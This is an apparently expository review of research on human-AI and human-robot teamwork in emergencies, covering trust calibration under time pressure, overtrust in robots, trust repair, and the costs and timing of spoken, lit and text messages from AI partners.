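An adaptable partner changes only when someone tells it to, so it doesn't have to guess about people. The medic knows what it is doing, and no one is surprised mid-rescue to find that the drone has stopped searching the basement to help someone else. Predictability seems to matter most when people are busiest. In *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), people rated their trust at 3.54 out of 5 for a robot that had learned in advance when to help, 3.20 for one that kept adjusting to the person during the task, and 3.04 for one that followed fixed rules. When people were overloaded, they found the robot that kept adjusting less smooth to work with.

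Privacy is another reason to prefer commands. A nurse can choose whether to give the machine an order, but she can't easily stop her pupils widening. A hospital that records its nurses' heart rates and estimated stress could learn that a ward is understaffed, but it could also use the record against a nurse after a patient dies.

One argument for a partner that adapts without being asked is that an overloaded person has no attention to spare for giving instructions, and someone with tunnel vision may not even realise that she needs help. This is persuasive for extreme cases, but the evidence on more ordinary pressure is mixed. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, letting people choose how much the automation explained didn't make them better at judging when to use it, but in the second of its two experiments, having the choice didn't slow them down or increase their workload. Some experiments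 have found that people under high stress work more actively and feel more confident when they control the automation themselves.

Work agreements let people give the instructions in advance. Leijnse (2021) describes them in *Designing Adjustable Work Agreements for Hybrid Intelligent Disaster Management* as explicit commitments between people and an AI agent about what each must, may or must not do. Her agreements for firefighters cover whom the agent notifies when the weather turns dangerous, how it notifies them, and whether a robot takes over the firefighter's task. A crew might agree, for example, that if the wind starts blowing a toxic cloud towards a firefighter, the agent warns him by voice, tells the team leader and sends in the robot. Because the wind triggers these actions, nobody has to wear a sensor or issue a command during the emergency.

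Thirteen professional firefighters and eleven specialists in human-agent teamwork assessed the design. Leijnse concludes that such agreements would probably improve team performance significantly, but this reflects what the participants expected. She simulated how the agreements would work and did not measure whether real crews did better with them. Agreements also cover only what people have thought of in advance, so a rule about the wind won't help a firefighter who is struggling because he has been awake for twenty hours.

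Teams can combine the two approaches. The guidelines in *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans with Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* include both adaptive task allocation and prepared routines. A crew could agree that the partner may hold back routine messages whenever it detects signs of overload, but may take over a task only on a spoken order. That order could come from the person in trouble or from the team leader. Leijnse's agreements include the team leader as well as the firefighter, and a leader standing a few metres back may notice that someone is struggling before any sensor detects it.

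## Whether people under time pressure trust the partner correctly

A crew can agree beforehand what its partner may do, but during the emergency someone must still decide whether to believe it about each casualty. People's trust often depends on factors other than the partner's reliability. In Spenceley and Mehta's study, mission commanders trusted a robot navigator less than a person who gave the same prompts. Sharing a medic's priorities doesn't make a machine more reliable, but the medics McVay and colleagues tested trusted a machine more when it shared theirs.

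Time pressure could make people trust the partner too much or too little. A medic with no time to check a casualty icon on a phone may accept it anyway, or may ignore the phone because reading it takes time.

### How far advice moves people

Researchers often measure reliance by the weight of advice, which compares a person's answers before and after seeing the advice:

weight of advice = |final − first| / (|final − first| + |final − advice|)

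Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, the AI's estimate is 60%, and she settles on 51%. She has moved 11 of the 20 points towards the AI's estimate, so the weight she gave the advice is 11/20, or 0.55. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. A high weight is good if the advice was right and bad if it was wrong, so you can't tell from the weight alone whether her trust is calibrated.

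*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) collected estimates like these from 28 pathology experts. The estimates matter because one kind of DNA test requires at least 25% tumour cells. Each expert judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged the same images with the AI's estimate on the screen from the start. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

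The AI reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. This improvement was statistically significant (p < 0.01), but the countdown had no significant main effect on accuracy (p = 0.19). The weight of advice rose slightly under time pressure, from 0.49 to 0.55 (p < 0.01). Someone who began at 40 and saw advice of 60 would end at about 50 without the countdown and 51 with it.

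Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often people moved their estimates across the 25% threshold in line with the AI. These changes corrected 29 wrong judgements and overturned 38 correct ones. The researchers used the 38 cases, about 7% of the 560 estimates made with the AI, as their measure of automation bias. The AI still improved the estimates overall, because an estimate can become more accurate and still cross to the wrong side of the threshold. For example, if the true figure is 27% and a pathologist moves from 60% to 24%, her error shrinks from 33 points to 3, but her judgement becomes wrong. The difference between 38 and 29 is also small enough to be due to chance.

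Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, since 19 happened with the countdown and 19 without it. Their average error was larger with the countdown (27.8 points against 19.4), but 19 cases in each condition are too few to tell whether the difference is real.

The two-week gap also means that part of the rise from 0.49 to 0.55 could be inconsistency rather than reliance. Estimates of tumour cells vary a lot, and a countdown may make them vary more. If a pathologist ignores the AI's 60 but happens to write 45 where she wrote 40 two weeks earlier, the formula gives her a weight of 0.25. It gives the same weight if she moves away from the advice, from 40 to 30. A second round without the AI would have shown how much people's answers change anyway and how many of the 38 reversals would have happened without advice.

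Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, used the same experiment to examine what happens when the person and the AI make similar mistakes. When the AI's wrong estimate was close to the expert's own earlier error, a statistical model of the final answer gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.60 and the expert's 0.25. When the two were further apart, the weights were 0.43 for the AI and 0.47 for the expert. People also felt surer of their answers when the AI's estimate was close to their own (3.87 against 3.24 on a five-point scale). The weights are uncertain because a model can't easily separate the influence of two nearly equal numbers. The confidence ratings are more worrying for an emergency team, since a doctor who feels sure has little reason to look again.

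The researchers had expected time pressure to strengthen this effect, but it seemed to weaken it. For each extra point between the AI's figure and a person's earlier estimate, the final answer was another 0.65 points away from the AI's figure without the countdown, and 0.56 points with it. The researchers suggest that hurried experts rely on the AI whether or not it agrees with them, but they did not report a test of the difference between the two figures.

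### Staying with whatever came first

Other experiments seem to conflict on whether time pressure makes people rely on AI more or less. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), 47 people used students' backgrounds and past results to predict whether they would pass a class. Participants saw the AI's prediction from the start and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each case. In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction. Participants disagreed with these wrong predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The researchers had also told them that the AI was 85% accurate, when only 58% of the predictions in the test were right, so more time helped participants recover from a false impression of the AI.

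In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023), people answered a spatial or counting problem themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion. They generally kept their first answer, but they were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to make the final decision.

The order of events explains much of this disagreement. People tend to stay too close to their starting point, which psychologists call anchoring. Adjusting away from it takes effort, and people stop sooner when they are short of time. Hurried people stayed with the AI's answer in the experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, where they started from it, and with their own answer in the experiment by Cao and colleagues, where they started from that. The pathologists fit the same pattern, since they had the AI's estimate from the start and had made their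 own two weeks earlier.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports a single experiment that varied when people saw an AI's recommendation. The 316 participants were given logic puzzles in which they chose a medicine for a sick alien by applying a set of rules to its symptoms. Some saw the recommendation with the puzzle, and others only after answering. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Half of the participants worked against a timer that allowed 60 seconds per puzzle but didn't cut anyone off.

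When people saw the AI's recommendation before answering, time pressure raised the share of poor recommendations that their answers matched from 41% to 59% (p = 0.008). When they answered first, the share rose from 36% to 44%, which the researchers call marginal. This supports the idea that time pressure does more harm when advice comes first, but it doesn't show the tendency Cao and colleagues found for hurried people to keep their own answers. Some of the matches would have happened without the AI, because a person can make the same mistake independently.

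*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) fits the pattern less well. Its 302 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They all answered alone before seeing the AI's advice, and in one condition they earned a bonus only for a correct answer within 30 seconds. When the advice came with a written explanation, time pressure made people less likely to switch from a wrong answer to correct advice, and less likely to keep a correct answer when the advice was wrong (p < 0.01 for both).

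Hurried people seem to have become worse at telling good advice from bad, since they neither resisted wrong advice better nor corrected more of their own mistakes with the AI's help. One participant, though, described just going along with the AI when the clock was running. The task may explain some of this, because people can detect fake reviews only 55% of the time, barely better than chance, and so had little basis for judging the AI's advice. The hurried participants also rushed more than they had to, taking about 20 of the 30 seconds.

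| Experiment | What people had first | Effect of less time |
|---|---|---|
| Rastogi and colleagues | AI's prediction | Disagreed less with wrong predictions (48% against 67%) |
| Rosbach and colleagues | AI's estimate | Weight of advice rose (0.55 against 0.49) |
| Swaroop and colleagues | AI's recommendation | Matched more poor recommendations (59% against 41%) |
| Swaroop and colleagues | Own answer | Matched slightly more (44% against 36%) |
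| Cao and colleagues | Own answer | Followed the AI less |
| Haduong and Smith | Own answer, often a guess | Told good advice from bad less well when it came with a written explanation |

So people under time pressure tend to stay with whichever answer came first, if they have some reason to believe it. The evidence comes from a few quite different tasks, and only the pathologists were doing their usual work.

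People can be misled by a faulty AI partner even without time pressure. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, let people consult an AI assistant on reasoning questions while secretly controlling whether it was accurate. In the first of their three experiments, people were 25 percentage points more accurate than without the AI when the assistant was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. The pattern persisted in the second experiment, which added time pressure. An accurate assistant made up for some of the accuracy people lost by hurrying, while a faulty one made their answers worse. People who used the assistant also felt more confident, even after errors.

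### When the advice should appear

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the advice gives them their own starting point. This may partly explain why wrong recommendations, which came late, did little visible harm in the trauma experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues. But a doctor who holds on to her own answer may also ignore correct advice. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared showing advice before and after people reading X-rays gave their own answer. Swaroop and colleagues cite it for the concern that experts may pay less attention to a recommendation once they have their own answer.

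Answering before seeing the AI's recommendation also takes longer. Under time pressure, people in the alien experiment took 55 seconds per puzzle when they answered first and 41 seconds when they saw the recommendation first, with almost the same accuracy scores (0.76 and 0.74). On these averages, someone working for 20 minutes would finish about 22 puzzles and score 17 points by answering first, or finish 29 and score 22 points by seeing the recommendation first. Without the AI, they would score about 14 points.

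Which order is better therefore depends on how much harm a delay would do. At a site with 54 casualties, an extra 14 seconds for each adds up to almost 13 minutes, so a medic might reasonably prefer to see the machine's triage category straight away. For a decision such as whether to operate on a child's brain, an extra 14 seconds may be worth taking to guard against a wrong recommendation. During a cardiac arrest, there is no time for a separate round of answers.

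A partner could also show confident advice at once and hold back doubtful advice until the medic has looked at the patient herself. Rastogi and colleagues tested a related idea by giving people 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. Overall accuracy was about the same as with other ways of dividing the time, but when people could see the AI's confidence, the scheme helped them reject predictions that were both wrong and uncertain. A partner can't give a medic more time, but it can change when she sees its advice. Timing advice by confidence works only if the partner is less confident in the cases it gets wrong.

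People also differ in how much they rely on the AI. Swaroop and colleagues could predict from the first ten minutes who would rely on it too heavily in the next ten. On hard puzzles, these people's accuracy rose from 55% to 70% when the advice came after their own answer, while the others' accuracy did not improve. The analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but a hospital could look for the same difference in drills and decide beforehand whether each clinician sees the advice before or after answering.

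Drills may change how people use advice. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the timer. Once they had worked with the timer, they kept working fast in the blocks without it. A team that always practises at full speed might therefore keep using the partner hurriedly even when it has time to check.

### Following a robot that had just gone wrong

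The best-known evidence of overreliance in an emergency involves a robot rather than written advice. Robinette and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, had a robot lead people one at a time to a meeting room. For half of them, the robot went into the wrong room on the way and drove in circles. While each person was in the meeting room, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. The robot, which a hidden operator controlled, then pointed towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building. People could also leave by the door they had come in through, which had an exit sign.

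All 26 participants followed the robot, including the half who had just seen it fail. The researchers then tested more obvious failures on a few other people. Even when the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most of them did not leave the way they had come in. The researchers suggested that people had treated the robot as an authority in an emergency.

The result is striking, but the experiment was small. If 13 out of 13 people follow a robot after an error, the true share could still be as low as about 75%. A robot that gets lost on the way to a meeting may also still have the right evacuation route, and some participants may have assumed that a university would not lead them into a real fire.

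Later experiments have made it harder to conclude that people in emergencies simply trust robots too much. *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues, 2024) cites findings that people trust robots less after poor performance in urgent, high-risk situations, and its own participants lost trust when robots stopped responding. Participants in this study reported how much they trusted the robots, whereas the evacuation experiment is famous for what people did. The same person may think less of a robot after it gets lost and still follow it when the corridor fills with smoke, because she has to go somewhere and the robot is showing a direction.

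### Trust between strangers

Emergency teams often include people who have never met, and in future they may include robots that nobody on the team has used. Researchers use the term "swift trust" for the provisional trust that lets such a team start work. Without a shared history, people judge by surface cues, such as how well made a robot looks, and by what they already believe about the organisation that sent it.

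Milivojevic and colleagues studied this with 22 people, most of whom had never worked with robots. Each participant searched a large room for imaginary gas leaks with two wheeled robots driven by hidden operators. Participants could inspect some pipes alone but had to call a robot for others. For half the participants, the robots stopped responding to calls for three minutes, and a tablet showed that the robot was unavailable.

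After the search, people who had experienced the interruption trusted the robots significantly less than the others. They had sent about 35 messages to the two robots, compared with 12 in the other group, and had taken 8 minutes 28 seconds to finish, compared with 6 minutes 15 seconds. The extra time was shorter than the interruption, so it may reflect only waiting and not a lasting effect of lost trust. The number of joint inspections did not differ significantly between the groups. People used the robots once they answered again, perhaps because they couldn't finish the job otherwise.

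Participants often trusted the robots for reasons that were weak evidence of reliability. One assumed the university would not have brought a machine that might fail. Some thought one robot was much faster than the other, although the two had identical hardware and moved at about the same speed. Most chose a robot because it was nearby. Swift trust is therefore likely to be poorly calibrated at first, and a short emergency gives people few chances to correct it.

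People also disagreed about why the robots were unavailable. Some thought the robots were doing something more important, and others found them rude or selfish. One person first suspected a signal fault but began to question the robots' integrity after the third or fourth failed call. A more informative message than "unavailable" might have prevented some of this confusion while taking almost no extra time.

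### Winning trust back

Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, tested how a robot's explanation for refusing help affects trust, using a firefighting computer game with 38 players. Halfway through, the robot refused a call for help for 30 seconds. Half of the players read only that it was busy, while the others read that it had to help someone else evacuate first. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 at nine points in the game.

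| Message | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little to reduce the immediate drop in trust, but trust was significantly higher at the end among players who had received it (p = 0.026). The result was less clear on a longer questionnaire given before and after the game, where trust scores fell by 6.4 points without the explanation and by 5.8 with it. These drops are nearly the same size, although Webb and colleagues treat only the 6.4-point drop as meaningful because only it was statistically significant.

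The message would take about seven seconds to say aloud, which a firefighter can usually spare. But players regained trust more slowly, over the second half of a game that lasted about 20 minutes, while the robot was helping them again. If a firefighter has to decide within half a minute whether to rely on the robot, an explanation may not change her mind in time.

In a 2015 study by Robinette's group, people in a virtual office evacuation saw a robot make a mistake. Apologies and promises did not restore trust when the robot gave them immediately afterwards, but they did when it gave them while asking people to follow it again. However, that is also when people have the least time to listen. By contrast, *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) describes a research review in which apologies worked better soon after the failure, and no method of repairing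 trust was consistently the best.

A repair can also restore more trust than is warranted. The robot in the firefighting game had a good reason to refuse, so players were right to trust it again. But if a drone has missed a casualty because its camera can't see through dust, an apology might restore trust in a machine that will miss the next one too. A more useful message would identify the fault and the area it affects, so that the medic knows which rooms to search again.

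### Enough trust for the task

Webb and Hunt argue that teams should aim for enough trust to do the task at hand rather than try to restore full trust after every failure. They call this satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting something good enough instead of searching for the best. The amount of trust needed changes during a mission. A team needs little trust to use a slow rover to map an empty building, but flying an unreliable drone close to civilians takes far more trust than its reliability justifies.

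When people trust a robot too little for a task, the team can try to raise their trust, or take more control so that the task requires less of it. A firefighter who would not let a rover choose its own route through a damaged building might still use it if a person steers. When people trust a robot too much, a warning about its limits can lower their trust. One participant in the experiment by Milivojevic and colleagues said their trust had returned only to "half trust" after the interruption, which could be reasonable for a robot that might fall silent again.

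The proposal is more realistic than asking for complete trust, but people can trust a robot enough to cooperate with it even when its reliability doesn't justify that trust. In the 2016 evacuation, people trusted the robot enough to follow it, and some would have followed it into a dark room. A team therefore has to set its threshold by how reliable the robot is and how much harm an error would do, and then check whether people trust the robot too much as well as too little. Webb and Hunt include warnings for this purpose, but a person or the robot has to detect the problem in time to give one.

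Under Webb and Hunt's proposal, people would need to report how far they trust the robots, learn how the robots make decisions, and agree when a person should take over, all before the emergency. Webb and Hunt accept that a team of strangers with an unfamiliar robot can't do all of this, and suggest that emergency services adopt common rules so that newcomers already know them. They rule out questionnaires during the mission and would instead infer trust from behaviour, such as how often people override a robot or how closely they move in step with it. Nobody has yet tested the whole scheme in an emergency team.

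Taking control may be the fastest of these remedies to start, since it could need only a button press or a spoken order. But steering a robot through rubble occupies someone for minutes. A medic with her hands on a patient can't do it, so the team needs a spare person, such as a crew member at the launch area in DARPA's contest.

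## Whether communication with the partner saves effort or adds to it

Many remedies for misplaced trust, such as warnings and explanations, are messages that someone has to stop and take in. A nurse who hears which drawer holds the epinephrine doesn't have to search for it. But if the announcement comes while the leader is calling out the dose, the nurse may miss the dose.

A rough calculation shows what a spoken message has to achieve. Suppose n people hear a message that lasts t seconds, and it has a probability p of saving one of them s seconds. If everyone's time counts equally, the message saves time overall when

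ps > nt

Suppose a crash cart's loudspeaker plays "Drawer 3" to a team of ten. The phrase lasts one second, so the team spends ten seconds listening in total. If this spares a nurse a 15-second search, the team saves five seconds overall. If she would have known the drawer half the time anyway, the expected saving falls to 7.5 seconds, which is less than the time spent listening. A phrase twice as long would take 20 seconds of the team's time, more than the search would take even if she had no idea where to look.

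In a real emergency, a lost second matters more for some people than for others. The time a nurse spends searching may delay a drug, while a colleague writing notes barely notices a second of speech. An interruption can also waste far more time than it takes if it makes someone lose track of a dose.

The channel also affects how much effort communication takes. People can hear speech while watching the patient, but it competes with other conversation. A light doesn't interrupt conversation, but people facing away won't see it. People can read text when they are free, so it suits routine updates better than urgent ones.

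### Speech and lights on a crash cart

In the hospital exercise with the infant mannequin, Tanjim and colleagues randomly assigned staff to a cart that spoke drawer numbers aloud, a cart that used blinking lights to indicate the right drawer, or an ordinary cart. Four groups used each type of cart. Of the 45 workload forms, 19 came from staff with the speaking cart, 11 from staff with the blinking cart and 15 from staff with the ordinary cart.

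According to the paper's abstract, speech significantly reduced mental demand and effort compared with both lights and an ordinary cart, but the detailed results are weaker. The carts did not differ significantly when all six workload ratings were tested together (p = 0.086). Among the separate ratings, only effort differed significantly (p = 0.006), and it was lower with speech than with lights (p = 0.021) or the ordinary cart (p = 0.019). The difference in mental demand fell just short of significance (p = 0.054), and the only follow-up comparison the paper reports for it is between speech and lights (p = 0.042).

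The effort result would remain significant after a simple correction for testing six ratings, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008. But people in the same session had the same colleagues and distraught relative, so their ratings were not fully independent. About half of the people with the speaking cart returned a form, compared with 29% of those with the lights, and those who responded may have had different experiences from those who didn't.

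Frustration was slightly higher with the robotic carts, though not significantly (p = 0.154). Tanjim and colleagues noticed that staff sometimes asked for items that weren't in the cart, and the operator had no prompt to tell them. A nurse may then keep waiting for an answer when she should send someone to the storeroom.

The companion laboratory study gave clearer results. Tanjim and colleagues recruited 84 people, who worked in groups of three or four on five-minute resuscitation procedures. Of these, 39 had a clinical background, but 33 of them had six months' experience or less. Each group worked with three versions of the cart:

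| Finding items | Medication reminders | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Lights | Lowest |
| Lights | Speech | In between |
| No help | No help | Highest |

All six workload ratings differed significantly between the versions. Which cart people used accounted for 8% to 16% of the variation in each rating, after allowing for differences between people. But both jobs changed channel at once, so the study can't show whether people benefited from hearing the drawer number or from not hearing the reminders. The hospital exercise favours the first explanation, because its comparison covered only finding items.

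The best combination, speech for drawer numbers and lights for reminders, is surprising. Only one person needs a drawer number, and that person is probably standing at the cart and could see a light. A reminder about the next dose matters to the whole team, and Tanjim and colleagues warn that people away from the cart may miss its lights. Speech may have worked well for drawer numbers because someone had just asked for an item and was listening for the answer, whereas a spoken reminder could interrupt a conversation.

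People may also have missed some of the silent reminders, and a reminder that nobody notices adds no workload. Participants in pilot sessions reported that the blinking caught their attention, which counts against this, but the published results consist of questionnaire ratings and don't include a count of late doses. Neither study reports whether the cart helped people find items faster.

In pilot sessions with 19 people, the loudspeaker first played "Kindly open drawer 1", and people often shuffled through the drawers while they waited for the phrase to finish. The researchers shortened it to "Drawer 1" and numbered the drawers so that nobody had to count them. Alert sounds worked less well because people couldn't tell what the cart was recommending, although participants thought sounds might suit quick, repetitive work such as chest compressions.

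Emergency rooms already have many alert sounds, and Tanjim and colleagues warn that a talking cart could worsen alarm fatigue in a small, loud room. Alarm fatigue is the tendency to stop responding to alarms after hearing too many that required no action. The clinicians in Zhang and colleagues' study who ignored their sepsis software showed a similar tendency. People in the crash-cart studies used each version for 5 or 15 minutes, too short to show whether they would still listen after a month.

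### How much explanation people can use

Some messages, such as a drawer number, rarely need explaining, but a medic may want to know why a drone's software put one casualty ahead of another. An autonomous partner is transparent when it makes people aware of its goals, actions, reasoning and expectations, which can include how confident it is. This could help people judge how much to trust it, but only if they have time to take in the information.

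Scali and Macredie argued in *Shared Mental Models as a Way of Managing Transparency* (2019) that a complex environment limits how transparent a partner can be. Time pressure leaves less time for explanations, while a large number of casualties or vehicles gives the partner more to explain. When software can predict events that people can't, its actions are harder to understand, so people need more explanation when they have less time for it. Software can keep up with faster situations than people can, but people can absorb only so much per minute, so the partner has to compress or omit information.

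If software explained each of the 54 triage judgements in DARPA's tornado scenario aloud, even 25-word explanations would take nine minutes in total at an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute.

Scali and Macredie propose switching to a more abstract picture of the situation. In their example, a software navigator directs a human pilot to a series of places. When there are few, it gives the exact position of each and the planned order of visits. When there are too many, it describes which parts of the map are crowded and gives an exact position only for the next stop. In a disaster, the equivalent might be "eight casualties in the north basement, two urgent", followed by the first casualty's location.

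The medic must have practised with both the summary and the complete list, and the partner must make it obvious when it switches between them. Otherwise the medic could mistake a summary for the complete list and assume there are no casualties in a room it leaves out. Scali and Macredie accept that abstraction loses detail. A summary of the basement might not show that one man's breathing is getting worse, so the partner would also need a rule for reporting exceptions.

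They offer this as an untested hypothesis. Language models have made part of the proposal easier to build, because they can rewrite an explanation at almost any length, but they don't give the medic more time to read it. Some of the explaining could happen in training, where a team can learn what the machine's categories mean and which injuries its sensors tend to miss. A short label might then be enough during the emergency.

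### AI advisers in search-and-rescue teams

A partner can also send messages about how people are working together. DARPA's *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams* describes ASIST, a programme to give machines the basic social skills they need to work with human teams. The programme ran for four years and used the video game Minecraft in its experiments. Researchers at Arizona State University generated public data from 1,160 games, according to ASU News' *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft* (2024).

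*Individual and team profiling to support theory of mind* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes an ASIST experiment with 113 teams of three. Each team searched a partly collapsed virtual building twice, for 17 minutes each time. A medic diagnosed and stabilised victims, an engineer cleared rubble, and a transporter moved quickly and could detect whether a room held a victim. The medic needed a teammate close by to stabilise a critically injured victim. Teammates talked over a voice link.

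Fifteen teams had no adviser, 14 had a human adviser, and 84 had one of six AI advisers built by different research groups. The AI advisers could observe what each player did and saw, but did not know where undiscovered victims were. They could act only by sending text messages to one or more players.

Bendell, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments*, counted 2,067 of these messages. The same research group sorted them by content and compared each team's mix of messages with its score in the second mission. The table combines results from two 2023 papers by Williams, Bendell and colleagues, *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action* and *The Role of Artificial Theory of Mind in Supporting Human-Agent Teaming Interactions*. A positive correlation means teams scored higher when that type made up a larger share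 of their messages.

| Type of message | Share of all messages | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|
| Encouragement or praise | 30.2% | −0.24 |
| What someone seems to be thinking or need | 14.5% | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Mission status, such as time left | 6.5% | 0.25 |
| Information, such as where victims are waiting | 3.2% | 0.32 |

Some of the encouragement was excessive. In one mission, an adviser sent "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times and "Great job adapting your behavior!" 11 times in 15 minutes, or about one encouraging message every 18 seconds. By contrast, players could act on a message that five stabilised victims were waiting for transport.

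Even the largest of these correlations accounts for only about 10% of the variation in scores, and they don't show that the messages caused the difference. Advisers may have sent more encouragement to teams that were already struggling. The same problem affects the messages about what people were thinking. Teams that received more of these scored lower (r = −0.29), but a player who needs help with a critical victim is more likely to get a message saying so.

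Players could place markers to tell teammates what was in a room, and advisers sometimes reminded them to do it. Among the 14 teams with one of the advisers, those that received a larger share of reminders tended to place fewer markers (r = −0.60). Bendell and colleagues write that the reminders reduced marker use, but an adviser that reminds people who forget would produce the same pattern even if every reminder helped.

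Sending fewer messages would not necessarily have helped either, since Williams and colleagues found no significant relationship between a team's score and the total number of messages it received. If the correlations reflect real effects, the content of the messages mattered more than how many there were.

Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues (2026), in *TRIBE*, sorted transcripts of the teams' own conversations into eight patterns by topic, then ranked the patterns by the teams' average scores. Teams with any of the six AI advisers differed significantly from unadvised teams in how they shifted between patterns, but teams with human advisers did not (p = 0.31). This could mean that human advisers fitted in better, or that they had little effect.

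The researchers also checked whether a team moved to a higher-ranked or a lower-ranked pattern after each message. Only one of the six AI advisers, built at the University of Southern California, had noticeably more good changes than bad. Of its 80 messages, 26 (32.5%) preceded a change for the better and 16 (20%) a change for the worse, but a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about one time in six. For the other five advisers, the good and bad changes almost balanced.

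Teams without an adviser used the higher-scoring patterns most often, and none of their missions fell into the worst pattern. Jalal-Kamali and colleagues conclude that the stronger teams happened to be the ones without an adviser. That may be right, but they judged the teams' strength from conversations during the missions, so the figures would look the same if the advisers' messages had made people communicate worse.

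Tests taken before the missions are a better guide to how strong a team was to begin with. Bendell and colleagues classified teams by their potential, using measures including navigation, gaming experience and attitudes to group work. They report that AI advisers strongly improved the performance of low-potential teams. This fits the calculation for the crash cart, since a message is more likely to save time if its recipient didn't already know what to do.

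### Choosing when to interrupt

The ASIST advisers sent messages while people were working. *Socratic* (2025) describes an AI coach that pauses the task instead. It monitors two people working together and estimates what each is planning. If their plans conflict and it decides to intervene, it pauses the task, asks them to reflect on their plans and recommends a course of action. Sixty-one people completed the online experiment, which included a simulated flood rescue.

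The coach's design includes a penalty for interrupting, but the designers set it to zero for the flood rescue. They reasoned that any small delay is justified if it helps the rescue. This holds when the advice is good and the delay is small. In a game, the flood pauses while two people read a message, but a patient in cardiac arrest gets worse during any pause in compressions. A system for real emergencies would need a penalty that changes from moment to moment and is high whenever stopping would harm someone.

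Teams have natural pauses, such as the drive to an emergency or the two minutes of chest compressions between rhythm checks. In the ASIST missions, most teams' conversations changed pattern between 10% and 20% of the way through, around the end of a two-minute planning period. A partner could give strategic advice before that point and keep later messages for new facts. This timing is a reasonable inference from how the teams talked, but the researchers did not compare early and late advice.

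### Voice assistants when both hands are busy

Unlike a blinking drawer or a text adviser, a language model can talk with someone while they treat a patient. Grace, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Communication in First Aid Response*, tested this in early 2024 with 25 people who had no first-aid training. Each entered a cubicle and found a mannequin pumping fake blood from a deep shoulder wound. A phone rang, and ChatGPT-3 answered as an emergency call taker. The researchers had told it to use fewer than 30 words at a time and always ask a follow-up question.

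Only five participants controlled the bleeding adequately. ChatGPT told 96% of participants to press on the wound and 92% to use cloth or gauze, but it told only 72% to keep pressing. Many people therefore heard the right instruction but did not carry it out well enough. The model had no camera, so it relied on untrained callers to report whether they were pressing hard enough.

The follow-up questions also took up attention. ChatGPT asked a question in 62% of its turns, and participants mostly just answered. In one session, it asked whether the victim was "conscious and breathing", and the caller answered no. This could mean that the victim was unconscious but breathing, or that the victim had stopped breathing, and the two call for different treatment. Asking only whether the victim was breathing would have avoided the confusion and taken less time.

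People tended to do better when a larger share of ChatGPT's turns contained commands (r = 0.52, p = 0.010). This suggests that direct instructions help, but the paper reports the same r and p values for a different pair of measures, so one of the two results may be a mistake. People also tended to trust ChatGPT less when the conversation had more turns (r = −0.52, p = 0.010). Long conversations may have reduced their trust, or people who were having trouble may have needed to talk for longer.

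The experiment had no comparison with a human call taker or with people working alone, so it can't show whether the conversation helped. The model is also several generations old. A current one would probably give more complete instructions, but it would still have to time them for someone who is frightened and has both hands on a wound.

Waiting for replies also takes time, but Grace and colleagues do not report how long ChatGPT took to respond. In the session with the confusing question, it replied to the caller seven times. If each reply had taken three seconds to begin, she would have waited 21 seconds in total. That might not matter while she is already pressing on the wound, but it would use up most of the 30 seconds that the hospital team had to begin chest compressions. Playing a short instruction immediately, before any questions, would reduce the problem.

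Participants' opinions were a poor guide to how well the conversation had worked. Average trust in ChatGPT was 18.0 out of 25 among those who controlled the bleeding and 18.6 among those who didn't. *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (2025) reports a similar result from a later ASIST experiment in simulated bomb disposal, where people answered an AI adviser's text messages by choosing from a set of replies. Across 1,095 missions, a team's score had no significant effect on how its members rated the adviser. Designers who ask people whether they liked the messages may therefore learn little about whether the messages helped.

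### Rules for messages

The crash-cart results support answering requests for items aloud, in as few words as possible. The ASIST results give weaker support to sending facts about the task instead of praise, but designers risk little by doing so, because rescuers lose almost nothing without the praise.

Other rules are plausible but untested. One of the physician assistants who operated the hospital cart wanted a button that would play "That item is not in this crash cart", and suggested replacing "Epinephrine" with "time for epinephrine". The longer phrase may be quicker to understand, because in a room where people are calling for drugs, a drug's name alone could be a reminder, a request or a repeated order. The operator also asked for a volume control and a timer.

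Sending a message only to the person who needs it should save everyone else effort. For example, a nurse could hear through an earpiece which drawer to open. But her colleagues would not know what she had heard, and might repeat the request or fail to notice a wrong answer. Private messages therefore seem better suited to locations than to doses, which the whole team may need to check.

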